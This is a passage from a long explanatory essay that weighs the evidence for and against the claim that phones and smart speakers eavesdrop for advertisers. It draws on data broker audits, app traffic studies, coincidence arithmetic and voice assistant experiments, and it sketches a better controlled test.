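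The inference from location is the most speculative part of this case. In Science in Poland's *i-Spy! Tech giants may not spy on us, but others do*, Adam Wójtowicz of the Poznań University of Economics and Business suggests that an advertising network could detect that two people spend time together and show one of them products that the other has searched for. The advertisement would then depend on their having met, whatever they talked about. Companies do collect the necessary location data, but Wójtowicz offers no measurements showing that they use it this way.

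### What friends' posts reveal

There is better evidence on how much friends reveal about what a person will write. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each mentioned most. They estimated how well an ideal program could guess a user's next word from earlier posts. Users who repeated longer runs of words from those posts were more predictable.

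When Bagrow and colleagues used only a person's own earlier posts to predict their next word, the remaining uncertainty was typically about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among 2^6.6, or about 97, equally likely words. From these figures they calculated an upper limit on how often any program could guess the next word correctly. The limit averaged 53%.

The upper limit is this high because the words need not be equally likely. If one word had a slightly better than even chance and thousands of others shared the rest, the uncertainty would be about the same as in a choice among 97 equally likely words. A program could then be right about half the time by always guessing the most likely word. The upper limit assumes this most favourable case, so real programs could do much worse.

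Bagrow and colleagues then estimated the limit on accuracy when predicting from the posts of many friends. It was 61% with the friends' posts alone and 64% with the person's own posts added. They concluded that a platform could keep about 95% (61/64) of its potential accuracy even if the person deleted their account.

The 95% figure overstates how much friends reveal. Posts by strangers gave an accuracy limit of 51%, or 80% of the potential accuracy by the same calculation, because people use many of the same phrases and discuss the same news. Knowing who someone's friends are therefore raises the limit by about 10 percentage points.

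Friends may reveal even less about someone who rarely posts. Everyone in the main sample had posts spanning at least a year. Users who posted about eight times a day were roughly 17% more predictable from their friends than those who posted once a day, though the margin of error was wide. The study also measured how well words could be predicted, which is very different from predicting what someone will buy.

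### A dinner conversation about kayaks

Suppose Anna has dinner at Ben's flat, and he tells her he wants to buy a kayak. Anna has never searched for one, but the next morning she sees advertisements for kayaks on Instagram and in a weather app. Ben had looked at kayaks online earlier in the week. The table shows how his search could have led to her advertisements, and how good the evidence is for each link.

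| Possible link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shop's website reports Ben's visit to Facebook | Documented by the FTC and Consumer Reports |
| Facebook matches the visit to Ben's account | Documented |
| Instagram shows Anna kayaks because her friend Ben is interested in them | Plausible: Mosseri says that friends' interests count, but not how much |
| An advertising network links their phones because Anna used Ben's Wi-Fi | Experiments support this for devices that share a connection for days; plausible for one evening |
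| An advertising network notices that their phones were in the same place | Plausible, but based on expert opinion |
| Anna resembles people who have bought kayaks | Platforms offer this kind of targeting, but whether it picked out Anna is unknown |
| An auction places the advertisement in the weather app | Documented |

Not all of these links are necessary. Anna might have seen the advertisement because of Ben's search, or because she lives near a lake and recently bought a roof rack. If Ben's search was the cause, his interest in kayaks led to both the conversation and the advertisement. Anna would then have seen the advertisement even if both phones had been switched off during dinner.

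This explanation shows that Ben's search could have produced the advertisement, but not that it did. The shop might have been advertising to everyone in the region that week. Supporters of the listening theory make a similar leap when they infer actual eavesdropping from microphone permissions and patents.

The explanation is also hard to disprove in any single case. Anna has many friends, and thousands of companies may hold data about her. Someone looking for a connection could probably find one for almost any advertisement, including one that matched her conversation by chance.

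Anna could download her Facebook data, but this would probably not settle the matter. The file would list companies that had sent data about her, but not Ben's searches or the reason she saw a particular advertisement. Even finding the kayak shop on the list would prove little, because advertisers also use such lists to exclude people who, for example, have already bought the product.

Better evidence would come from comparing people whose friends had searched for a product with similar people whose friends had not. Solomos and colleagues made this kind of comparison for devices on a shared connection, so that link is better supported than links based on friendship or location.

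## The case that inference is overrated

Perhaps nobody in the advertising business knew anything about Anna, and the kayak advertisement reached her by chance. Sceptics think both explanations so far, listening and prediction from traces, credit advertisers with too much knowledge. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that the industry's critics take its sales literature at face value.

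### How often chance would produce a match

Suppose a person sees 100 advertisements a day, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of strikingly matching something they recently talked about. They can expect 100/5,000 = 0.02 matches a day, or one every 50 days. A million such people would see 20,000 matches a day, and nearly all of them would see at least one in a year.

A chance of 1 in 5,000 is less generous than it may sound, because each advertisement can match any recent conversation. If the person has talked about 20 things, 100 advertisements make 2,000 possible pairs a day, and each pair needs only a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. People tend to overlook this kind of multiplication. In *Coincidences*, a review of the psychology, Johansen and Osman (2015) report that people typically guess a party must have well over 100 guests before two are very likely to share a birthday. But 57 guests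 give a 99% chance, because they form 1,596 pairs.

Nobody has measured the true chance of a match, so it is worth seeing how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Advertisements seen per day | Chance that each one matches | Average wait for one person | Matches per day among a million people | People with at least one match in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 50 days | 20,000 | over 99% |
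| 20 | 1 in 5,000 | 250 days | 4,000 | 77% |
| 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 500 days | 2,000 | 52% |
| 20 | 1 in 50,000 | 7 years | 400 | 14% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 27 years | 100 | 4% |

The assumption of 100 advertisements a day is reasonable. Esade's *Is your phone listening to you to sell personalized ads?* reports the Irish campaign group's estimate of 376 advertising auctions a day for the average European, about half the group's American figure. But people never look at many of the advertisements these auctions place, and many are repeats, so there are fewer new chances for a match than auctions.

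The definition of a striking match matters even more. Seeing a hotel advertisement a day after a conversation about holidays is common. The chance of seeing one for an obscure brand two minutes after somebody named it might be one in a million. Even then, a million people with 100 chances each per day would produce about 100 such stories a day, so chance can explain why the stories circulate. It could not easily explain several such matches in a year for the same person.

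Surveys give a rough check on the calculation. Even in the country with the lowest figure of the three surveyed, 52.6% of people say they have seen an advertisement that seemed to follow a conversation, according to the University of Minnesota's *Faculty Research in Focus*. When Segijn and colleagues asked how often this had happened in the past year, the average answer in each country was a little below "several times", which the survey defined as four or five. At 100 advertisements a day, four or five matches a year is about 1 in every 8,000 advertisements. Coincidence could plausibly produce that rate, but the agreement is weak evidence, because a slightly different guess about the chance of a match would have fitted the survey results badly.

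Coincidence also doesn't have to explain the matches alone. If crude targeting tripled the chance of a match, as in the pram example, the average wait would fall from 50 days to about 17, even though the advertiser would still know very little about any particular person.

### Selective noticing

The calculation includes every match, but people experience only the ones they notice. Psychologists have found that what someone has in mind affects what draws their attention. In the experiments reported in *The Rejection Template of Working Memory Operates after Attention Capture*, people searched a display while remembering other items. They were slower when the display contained distractors that matched the remembered items. The matching distractors first drew their attention, and then people learned to suppress them. *Three visual working memory representations simultaneously control attention*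 reports that up to three remembered items can draw attention at once.

These experiments used simple displays and lasted only moments. *Goal Control of Attention to Advertising* (Pieters and Wedel, 2007) came closer to everyday life by tracking people's eyes as they looked at the kinds of content found in real advertising. People trying to learn about the brand gave more attention to the text and less to the pictures than they otherwise would. Their purpose changed what they looked at within a few seconds. A conversation about kayaks would probably also draw someone's eye to a kayak, but none of these experiments tested the effect of a conversation.

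A bias in what people notice could matter a lot. Suppose a matching advertisement appears every 50 days, and a person notices one advertisement in five. If that rate also applied to matches, the person would notice one every 250 days. But if a recent conversation raised the chance of noticing a match to four in five, the wait would be about 62 days.

People also find coincidences more surprising when they happen to themselves, and in several experiments they judged their own coincidences less likely than similar ones that happened to others. Johansen and Osman describe a woman who won two lottery jackpots within months, which a newspaper called a one-in-a-trillion event. That was roughly the chance for one particular person, but the chance of it happening to somebody somewhere was closer to one in a million.

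The survey by Segijn and colleagues fits this pattern only in the United States. Americans who had never seen an advertisement match a conversation rated the likelihood of coincidence as an explanation at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 3.5 among those who had. But the first group had only 33 people, and the Dutch and Polish samples showed no significant difference. Some people may also have seen a match, put it down to chance and forgotten it.

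Many psychologists treat such reactions as poor reasoning about probability, but Johansen and Osman see noticing coincidences as a necessary by-product of looking for causes. In their account, people spot a surprising repetition, search for something that could have produced it, and call it a coincidence only if they find nothing more plausible than chance. Anyone who ignored surprising repetitions would miss real causes too. A phone with a microphone is an obvious possible cause, so suspecting it is not foolish.

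How much a match should raise suspicion depends on how often matches happen without listening. If someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that phones listen, and that a match is 50 times as likely if they do, one match should raise their estimate to about 5%, and a second, independent match to about 71%. The reasoning is sound, but the factor of 50 is a guess. If listening only doubled the likelihood of a match, two matches would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.4%. People who forget the advertisements that didn't match will tend to overestimate the factor.

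### When the advertisement came first

Sometimes the advertisement may have caused the conversation. Kröger and Raschke note that some commentators think people take in an advertisement without realising it, bring up the product later, and feel spied on when they see the advertisement again. Advertisers often show the same person the same advertisement many times, so seeing it again soon after the conversation would not be very surprising.

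Good experimental evidence supports the first step, that things in view steer conversation. Berger and Schwartz (2011), in *What Drives Immediate and Ongoing Word of Mouth?*, put each of 60 pairs of people in a small room. The experimenter pretended to have run out of materials and left for about ten minutes while a laptop in the corner secretly recorded the pair's conversation. For half the pairs, music CDs and books about job recruitment lay on another table. The rest saw accounting textbooks and books about studying abroad.

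People mentioned a product in 19% of conversations when it was in the room and in 2% when it was not. Related topics came up in 22% of conversations when the relevant product was in view and in 4% when it was not. Résumés, for example, came up in 25% of conversations held near the recruitment books and in 3% of the others. The more interesting products didn't come up more often than the dull ones, so a person who had started talking about accounting, for example, might not know why later.

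Berger and Schwartz also tested marketing messages on 1,687 volunteers in a campaign for Boston Market, an American restaurant chain. Half received emails that linked the restaurant to dinner, and the rest received more general ones. Among people who didn't already think of it as a place for dinner, the dinner emails raised the number of reported conversations by about 20%. This result fell just short of statistical significance, and the emails had no such effect on people who already made the connection.

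Objects on a table are harder to ignore than an advertisement on a phone, and the volunteers in the restaurant campaign had signed up to talk about products. Neither experiment tested whether people forgot what had prompted them. The reverse path could account for some matches, but nobody knows how many. It explains matches best for heavily advertised products and poorly for the obscure ones that make the most striking stories.

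### What brokers' profiles get wrong

If advertisers knew people well, the profiles they buy should at least get simple facts right. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) checked more than 90 audience segments from 19 data brokers. A segment is a set of web browsers that a broker has labelled, for example, "male" or "interested in travel". Brokers usually infer the label from browsing, for instance assuming that a visitor to make-up websites is a woman.

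In late 2016 the researchers matched the brokers' cookies with those of members of a paid survey panel who had stated their own age, gender and interests. They calculated how often each label was correct (its positive predictive value). The table compares the averages across brokers with estimates of each group's share of the population or of internet users.

| Label | Labels that were correct | Estimated share of people |
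|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Man | 42.3% | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

On these figures, an advertiser looking for men would have done better to pick people at random. The best broker got 63% of its "male" labels right and the worst 26%. Shared devices may explain some of the errors, since accuracy averaged 37% in households with children and 51% in those without, though even 51% is hardly better than chance.

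The comparison with chance may underrate the brokers, though. It assumes that half the panel was male. If only 40% were men, 42.3% would be slightly better than chance. For most of the combined labels, the researchers could check only men aged 25 to 44. That group makes up about 18% of internet users by the paper's figures, so 24.4% may also be modestly better than chance.

The interest segments look more accurate, but their apparent gains are uncertain because the labels are easy to get right and the population shares are rough. Someone counted as interested in sport if they played, watched or wanted to read about any sport. To estimate how many people were interested in travel, Neumann and colleagues used the share of Australians with a passport. For fitness, they used the share who exercised enough to benefit their health, although the panel had been asked about interest in fitness content.

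Brokers' labels are only one part of a campaign. Earlier in 2016, Neumann and colleagues had asked six advertising platforms to show a charity's advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54, letting them choose the data, the websites and the software that decided where to advertise. On average, 59% of the advertisements reached the right group, over twice the 26.5% expected by chance, with results ranging from 40% to 72%. The researchers could only speculate about why this was so much better than the brokers' labels. The platforms may have picked better brokers or suitable websites, and the two tests also used different sources to check people's age and gender.

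The audit is strong evidence that a broker's label can be badly wrong about an individual. It is weaker evidence about Facebook or Google, which can use what people do while logged in to their services and often know the age and gender users have stated. The tests also date from 2016 and relied on cookies, which some browsers now block, so they don't show how well the largest platforms predict today.

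### Limits that more data does not remove

Better records would correct many of these errors, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that some predictions about people's futures will stay poor however much data a company has. They are especially critical of software sold to predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job.

Prediction is limited partly because the future depends on events that have not happened yet. Whether Anna buys a kayak may depend on an invitation from a friend or an unexpected repair bill. Suppose that records like hers, used perfectly, could explain 20% of the differences between people in how much they will spend on boats next year. The best possible correlation between predicted and actual spending would be the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45. If both were normally distributed, the prediction would correctly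 rank about 65 out of 100 random pairs of people. Records on a billion more people would help a company approach this limit, but could not raise it.

A company could raise the limit by collecting new kinds of information about each person. But it would then have to learn how the different kinds combine, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that there may not be enough people on Earth to learn from. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts have about 8.6 billion possible combinations, more than the number of people alive. A predictor doesn't need an example of every combination, though, because many facts matter little and similar people often behave alike. The difficulty is greatest when an outcome depends on rare combinations of circumstances. People's habits also change, so old examples gradually become less useful.

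Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a contest in which researchers with thousands of facts about each family predicted later life outcomes poorly. Advertising is often an easier problem because it doesn't require predicting how someone's life will turn out. A person who has compared kayak prices all week may well buy a kayak soon. The argument about limits is therefore stronger for distant outcomes than for intentions a person has already revealed.

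Companies that sell predictions have good reason to play down these limits, and their customers can rarely check. Neumann and colleagues point out that brokers record only that someone has an attribute, never that they lack it. A customer can therefore find out whether the people on a list fit the label, but not how many suitable people the broker missed. The sellers of Active Listening could even invent a source of data. *Advertising Professionals’ Views on Advertising Seemingly Related to Offline Conversations* found that even the 74 professionals it surveyed had no consensus on whether advertisements based on conversations exist.

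### Why weak predictions can still pay, and still do harm

As in the pram example, a prediction that is mostly wrong can still be profitable if it improves the audience by more than it raises the price. So heavy spending on targeting doesn't show that the predictions are mostly right, though it is a common objection to the sceptics. Neumann and colleagues cite an estimate of $19.2 billion for US spending on data and related services from outside suppliers.

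In the Australian campaign, a targeted audience contained 2.23 times as many of the right men as a random audience of the same size. But ordinary display advertisements typically cost 2.51 times as much with targeting, at $4.20 per 1,000 rather than $1.67. Showing 1,000 of them to the right men would have cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without. Video advertisements cost far more to place, so targeting added only 58% to the price, and reaching the same men would have cost about $32 per 1,000 with targeting and $45 without. These are average prices, and an advertiser with its own customer data might pay much less. Spending on targeting therefore doesn't show how well companies know anyone, because some buyers profit from a modest improvement and others may be wasting their money.

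An inference can also hurt someone when it is wrong. A lender that bought a list of people "in financial difficulty" could turn away a person who had never missed a payment, and that person might never learn why. If a teenager secretly looks up pregnancy tests on the family tablet, a company may wrongly infer that her mother is pregnant and show the mother advertisements for baby clothes, which could reveal the daughter's secret.

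## What tests of phones and smart speakers found

If devices listen on behalf of advertisers, some record of nearby speech should leave the device, and the advertisements people see should shift towards what they said. Neither should happen if companies rely on ordinary data or if matches between advertisements and conversations are coincidences. Some researchers have intercepted the data that devices send. Others have talked or played audio about a chosen topic near a device and looked for matching advertisements.

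### What Android apps send

*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018), the scan of 17,260 Android apps mentioned earlier, is the largest study of phone traffic. The researchers took most of the apps from Google's store and the rest from three Chinese stores. They inspected the code of every app, then ran 9,100 of them, mainly those that asked to use the camera or microphone.

Each app ran on a real phone for up to 16 minutes while a program fed it as many as 5,000 random taps and other inputs. The researchers cleared the phone before each test and loaded it with two pictures, a video and a sound clip, to catch apps that uploaded stored files. They decrypted the phone's traffic and used software to search it for media files, most of which begin with a recognisable sequence of bytes (FF D8 FF for a JPEG picture).

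To check the method, Pan and colleagues wrote an app that uploaded sound, pictures and video in the formats Android phones commonly use. The software recovered everything except raw, uncompressed audio.

The researchers found no app sending audio, but they found 21 transfers of pictures or video and classed 12 of them as leaks. Users would not have expected nine of the leaks, and five were unencrypted (two were both). The delivery app GoPuff, for example, started recording the screen as soon as a user opened the app and sent the video to Appsee, an analytics company. The recording could include the user's postcode, and Android did not require the app to ask permission. GoPuff removed Appsee's software after the researchers reported the problem. These findings make the absence of audio more convincing because they show that the method could detect app behaviour that users did not know about.

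The study covered less than many reports of it suggest. Consumer Reports' *Is Your Smartphone Secretly Listening to You?* describes it as an analysis of more than 17,000 apps, but the researchers ran only about half of them. They tested the apps with random taps, which cannot log in to an account, so they missed much of what apps do after a login. They did not study iPhones or what apps did in the background, when a secretly listening app would have the most to record. They also don't mention playing speech near the phones, so an app that recorded only when it detected speech may have had nothing to record.

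The search could also miss transcripts. Two voice assistants in the study, Hound and Robin, transcribed speech on the phone and uploaded only the text.

Pan and colleagues tried to cover such gaps by inspecting unusually large uploads by hand, and found no hidden media. But they inspected only uploads of at least 100 kB, so they could have missed a text transcript. Sixteen minutes of continuous talk, at 150 words a minute and six bytes a word, would take up only about 14 kB.

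The study is weakest on Google itself. The researchers assumed that apps would reach the microphone only through Android's standard functions, and they left Google Play Services, Google's own background software, out of their check of large uploads. These choices were reasonable, since they were studying apps and Google's traffic was heavy. But eavesdropping by Google is the hardest kind to rule out, because Google makes the operating system, and the study barely tested for it. The study is good evidence that popular Android apps were not routinely uploading audio while in use in 2018, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

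### Playing pet-food advertisements to phones

An experiment that looks at advertisements avoids the problem with transcripts, because it doesn't matter how the information left the phone. The BBC's *Why phones that secretly listen to us are a myth* reports that in 2019 the security company Wandera put an iPhone and a Samsung phone in a room and played cat and dog food advertisements on a loop for 30 minutes. Two identical phones sat in a silent room. All four had Facebook, Instagram, Chrome, Snapchat, YouTube and Amazon installed, with every permission granted. Wandera repeated this at the same time of day for three days.

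No pet-food advertisements appeared on the phones exposed to the recordings. These phones also used about as much data and battery as the phones kept in silence, and far less data than a phone uses when someone talks to Siri or Google's assistant. This makes it unlikely that the apps were streaming audio. At the low recording rate used earlier, half an hour of sound would take up 3.6 MB.

A transcript of the same half hour would be only about 27 kB, which Wandera could easily have missed. The company could not explain why most of the Android apps used significantly more data in the silent room, while many of the iPhone apps used more in the noisy one.

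It is also unclear whether the apps were open during Wandera's test. The BBC reports that Wandera kept them open, but Help Net Security's *Is your smartphone secretly listening to you?* says they were closed and the phones locked. If Help Net Security is right, the test covered the background listening that Pan and colleagues left out, but not listening by an app in use.

The absence of pet-food advertisements is limited evidence against listening, because the test covered only two phones over three days, or six phone-days. If listening produced a pet-food advertisement on one in three phone-days, and the days were independent, the chance of seeing none in six would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, so Wandera would probably have seen at least one. If listening produced one on only one in ten phone-days, the chance of seeing none would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

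Neither account mentions checking whether searching for pet food would have made the phones show pet-food advertisements. Without that check, the lack of advertisements could mean either that the phones were not listening or that advertisers had no interest in two test phones with no shopping history. An eavesdropper might also ignore the sound of advertisements, because it reveals little about what anyone in the room wants.

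### The Spanish travel experiment

Researchers at Esade, a Spanish business school, and two other Spanish universities reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. As Esade describes it, they ran ten tests with 27 participants in all. In each test, up to three people talked for ten minutes within a metre of a phone with its microphone on. They followed written prompts from sealed envelopes, which included a topic, such as a trip to Rome or Budapest, and phrases to mention, such as "eating pizza". The participants then browsed social media and other websites, and for five days saved a picture of any advertisement related to the topic.

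In all ten tests, somebody received at least one advertisement related to tourism. In five, an advertisement featured the destination the group had discussed. The researchers concluded that phones listen to conversations and use them for advertising.

The sealed envelopes were a good precaution because participants could not have searched for the trip before they learned the topic. But Esade describes neither a comparison with people who talked about something else nor a count of the travel advertisements participants normally saw. The results are hard to interpret without at least one of these.

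Seeing a tourism advertisement is very common. If one advertisement in 100 is for travel, and each person in a group of three sees only 100 advertisements over the five days, the chance that at least one of the 300 is for travel is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. At a more realistic 100 advertisements a day each, it is nearly certain.

Coincidence could also explain the matches with particular destinations, though these are more interesting. If each person saw 100 advertisements a day, a group of three would see 1,500 in five days. Half of such groups would see their destination by chance if only about one advertisement in 2,200 featured it. Rome, Budapest and New York are popular enough to make that rate plausible.

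The total number of relevant advertisements also looks small. Esade's counts for the different websites and apps add up to 93, including 69 on Instagram. If the 27 participants each saw 100 advertisements a day for five days, they saw 13,500 in all, and fewer than 1% were relevant. At 20 a day each, the share would be about 3.4%.

The participants had also just spent ten minutes discussing a destination and had instructions to save advertisements for it, so they were likely to notice ones they would usually scroll past. Esade does not report whether anybody looked up the trip after the conversation, and a search would have been enough to attract travel advertisements.

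The experiment would have been much stronger if the researchers had also asked the people who discussed Budapest to save advertisements for Rome. If the Budapest group had seen as many advertisements for Rome as the people who discussed Rome, the conversation would have made no difference. The published result is therefore compatible with listening, but it is about what one would expect without it.

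### Speakers that wake by mistake

Smart speakers do send recordings of speech to their makers. *When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) examined how much they record when nobody has addressed them, testing seven speakers with assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The researchers played the speakers 134 hours of dialogue-heavy television, such as *The West Wing* and *Gilmore Girls*, and repeated the experiment several times. They filmed the speakers to detect the lights that come on at activation, and recorded network traffic. They then used the subtitles to find the words that had set off each activation, and excluded cases where a character had said the wake word.

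The speakers did not record constantly. Those that woke most often by mistake averaged about 0.4 times per hour, though Google's speaker reached 0.95 per hour during *The West Wing*. Apple's speaker sometimes woke to "I'm sorry" instead of "Hey Siri", and an Amazon speaker set to respond to "Echo" woke to "pickle". For most mistakes, the same line woke the speaker in fewer than a quarter of the repeats.

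Most of the recordings were short. Half the activations on Apple's speaker and some of Amazon's lasted at least four seconds, and one in ten on Apple's lasted at least ten seconds. The speakers sent audio to the companies' servers nearly every time they lit up.

These numbers help explain why people can be right that a speaker recorded them but wrong that the recording led to an advertisement. Suppose a speaker wakes by mistake 0.4 times per hour of conversation, in a home with four hours of conversation a day. It would make about 580 accidental recordings a year, some of which would contain private remarks. But the chance that it woke during any particular minute of conversation would be 0.4/60, or 1 in 150. Accidental recordings therefore happen too rarely to account for most of the matches people report, even if companies used every recording for advertising.

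The researchers did not test whether companies used the recordings, and listed what happens to them as an open question. Television dialogue also differs from talk at home. Unclear speech woke the smart speakers more often, so people who mumble or sit far away might activate them by mistake more often.

### What people tell Alexa on purpose

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues tested whether deliberate commands to a voice assistant affect advertising. They set up ten Amazon Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and internet address. They assigned each of nine speakers an interest, such as pets or fashion, and installed the 50 most reviewed Alexa apps in that category. A computer-generated voice then spoke the apps' sample commands. The tenth speaker was the control, with no apps or commands.

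The researchers then used each account to visit the same websites at the same time. They chose websites that run their advertising auctions partly in the visitor's browser, which let them see how much advertisers bid for each account. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they have information about, so higher bids for an account suggest that advertisers have received information about its user.

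Installing the apps made no clear difference to the bids, but talking to the apps did. The table compares the bids for each account with those for the silent one.

| Interest | Median bid, relative to silent account | Average bid, relative to silent account | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets and animals | 5.2 times | 1.5 times | Yes |
| Religion and spirituality | 4.0 times | 2.1 times | Yes |
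| Connected car | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | Yes |
| Dating | 3.3 times | 1.3 times | Yes |
| Navigation and trips | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | Yes |
| Fashion and style | 3.0 times | 2.6 times | Yes |
| Smart home | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | No |
| Wine and beverages | 2.2 times | 2.0 times | No |
| Health and fitness | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | No |

The paper's summary mentions bids up to 30 times higher, but that figure compares the highest bids with the silent account's average. The bids also overlapped a good deal. Even for the pets account, which showed the largest effect, a randomly chosen bid would be higher than one for the silent account only about 71% of the time.

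The bids alone do not show that advertisers knew what the commands were about. The silent account had no activity, so advertisers may have bid more for the others because someone was using them. Comparing pet advertisers' bids for the pets account with their bids for the wine account, for example, would have tested this better.

Amazon's own records are more direct evidence. When Iqbal and colleagues requested the data Amazon held on each account, the fashion account's file listed fashion and beauty as advertising interests. Other inferences were less sensible, such as pet supplies, which later appeared in the smart-home account's file. Amazon supplied interests for only three of the nine accounts.

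The advertisements themselves gave little evidence of targeting. The researchers collected 20,210 and examined by hand the 334 most likely to reflect the commands. A dehumidifier advertisement appeared seven times, only for the health account, which had an app that reported air quality. But only the religion account received advertisements for a Wi-Fi router and a Kindle, which have no obvious connection to religion. Someone who saw only the dehumidifier advertisement could easily mistake it for proof of targeting.

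After the researchers released an early version of the paper, Amazon changed its public information to say it uses people's interactions with Alexa for advertising. So speech can influence advertisements, at least when someone deliberately speaks to the device. Neither this experiment nor the one with television programmes tested whether accidental recordings have the same effect.

### Newer tests of voice assistants

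Researchers have since studied the labels that companies attach to accounts for advertisers. In *From Speech to Data*, Ma and Chen (2024) tested whether Google uses the sound of a person's voice as well as the words. They built up an invented browsing history on each account, stopped browsing, and then gave a Google speaker commands that revealed no interests, such as setting a timer. They used a voice of the opposite sex to the one Google had assigned the account. Up to five of the eight labels they tracked changed afterwards.

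In one account, the education label rose from a high-school diploma to a bachelor's degree, and the income label from moderately high to high. Ma and Chen concluded that Google was using the voice recordings. But the gender label stayed female despite the male voice, which would be odd if the sound of the voice caused the changes.

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation. It compared the assistants of Amazon, Google and Apple, and found that Google labelled new accounts even if nobody had used them. Labels took about 18 days to appear on Google and eight on Alexa. A label that changed after Ma and Chen stopped browsing might therefore have been a delayed result of the browsing, or it might have changed anyway. An identical account with no voice commands would have shown which.

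Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues confirmed that Amazon uses some of what people say to Alexa. Commands produced advertising labels every time, but general questions never did. Siri produced no labels. A phone experiment lasting three or five days would end too soon to detect an eavesdropper that took as long as Google did to update its labels.

There is less recent research on phones. In *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices*, Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha (2025) reviewed 171 papers to find out whether devices can secretly record private conversations, with a focus on young people. They concluded that devices, especially smart toys, had covertly captured personal data, but they ran no experiments and found relatively few papers on what companies do with recordings. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal's *Is Your Phone Listening To You?* still cited research on Android apps as evidence against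 constant listening. Phones have changed a lot since Pan and colleagues and Wandera published their results in 2018 and 2019.

### A test that could settle it

Willison argues that if phones were listening for advertisers, somebody would have demonstrated it by now. He compares the theory to claims of paranormal powers, which nobody could prove even when the magician James Randi offered a million dollars. The argument is reasonable against crude listening, where a phone might show kayak advertisements after every conversation about kayaks, but less convincing against listening that only occasionally changes an advertisement, because an informal test would rarely detect it.

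Some informal tests could not detect listening. The Australian university Swinburne (2021) suggested turning off microphone access for every app, talking about a product and waiting a few days. It said that a lack of matching advertisements would suggest the phone was not listening. But apps that had been listening would also produce no matches once they lost microphone access. The result is informative only when compared with that of a phone whose microphone is on.

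A better experiment would use pairs of identical phones with the same apps, permissions and browsing history. One phone in each pair would sit in a room where people talk, and the other in a silent room. The phones would use separate internet connections, since advertisers may link devices that share a connection.

The researchers would pick topics at random from a long list of products that companies advertise but few people buy in any given month, such as banjos and beekeeping suits. This would stop them from unknowingly choosing something that was already popular or that they had recently looked up. They would make the draw on paper, leave their own phones outside and never search for the products. People would then talk about wanting to buy the products, rather than play a recorded advertisement, which might not interest an eavesdropper.

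Every phone would save all the advertisements it received for at least three weeks, to allow for the delays seen on Google. Other people would decide which advertisements matched the topic, without knowing whether each one came from a phone in the talking room or the silent one. This method, called blind coding, would prevent the problem in the Spanish experiment, where the participants knew what they hoped to find.

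The experiment also needs a third set of phones on which somebody searches for the products. If matching advertisements do not appear even on those phones, the test cannot detect targeting, and a lack of matches in the talking room would not be evidence against eavesdropping.

The number of trials needed, each testing one topic on one phone, depends on how often matches occur by chance. If a phone receives 100 advertisements a day for 21 days, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the topic (the figure used earlier for coincidences), the chance of at least one match is about 2,100/100,000, or 2%.

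Now suppose that listening would raise this to 6%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called the power of the test, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of trials needed in each group is then roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of a match without and with listening. For 2% and 6%, the part in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0564 = 0.076, and the squared difference is 0.0016. The answer is about 373, and a slightly more careful formula gives 375. With that many trials, researchers would expect about 8 matches in the silent room and 22 or 23 in the other.

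| Matches in silent room | Matches in talking room | Trials needed in each room |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | about 140 |
| 2% | 6% | about 375 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |

This is far more than Wandera's six phone-days or the ten tests in Spain, but 75 pairs of phones could provide 375 trials per room if people talked about five unrelated products near each phone. The researchers would want somewhat more, because five results from the same phone are not fully independent.

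If 2% of trials in each room produced a match, the result would rule out anything like the reliable eavesdropping that many people describe, whether the phone sent audio or text and whether an app or the operating system was responsible. But no such experiment could rule out listening completely. The true difference between the rooms could still be as large as about two percentage points, so listening might have doubled the number of matches undetected. The result would also apply only to the phones, apps and country tested.

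If there were more matches in the talking room, the researchers would still need to find out why. They could repeat the experiment with the phones' microphones disconnected. If the extra matches disappeared, sound was responsible, and the researchers could then reconnect the microphones and remove access to them one app at a time. If the extra matches persisted when no app could use the microphone, that would point to the operating system.

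## How well traces reveal personality and private attributes

Ordinary data can explain uncanny advertisements only if the data reveal a lot about people. The best-known evidence comes from Facebook Likes, which users clicked to show approval of pages about bands, brands, causes and jokes. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel reported that Likes could be used to predict attributes ranging from sex and politics to intelligence and drug use.

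### From a table of Likes to a prediction

The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that let people take psychological tests and donate their results and profiles to research. The study covered 58,466 volunteers in the United States. Most had filled in a 20-question personality questionnaire, and smaller groups had taken an intelligence test or answered questions about smoking, alcohol and drugs. The researchers took sex, age, politics, religion and sexual orientation from people's profiles, and judged the ethnicity of 7,000 volunteers from their profile pictures.

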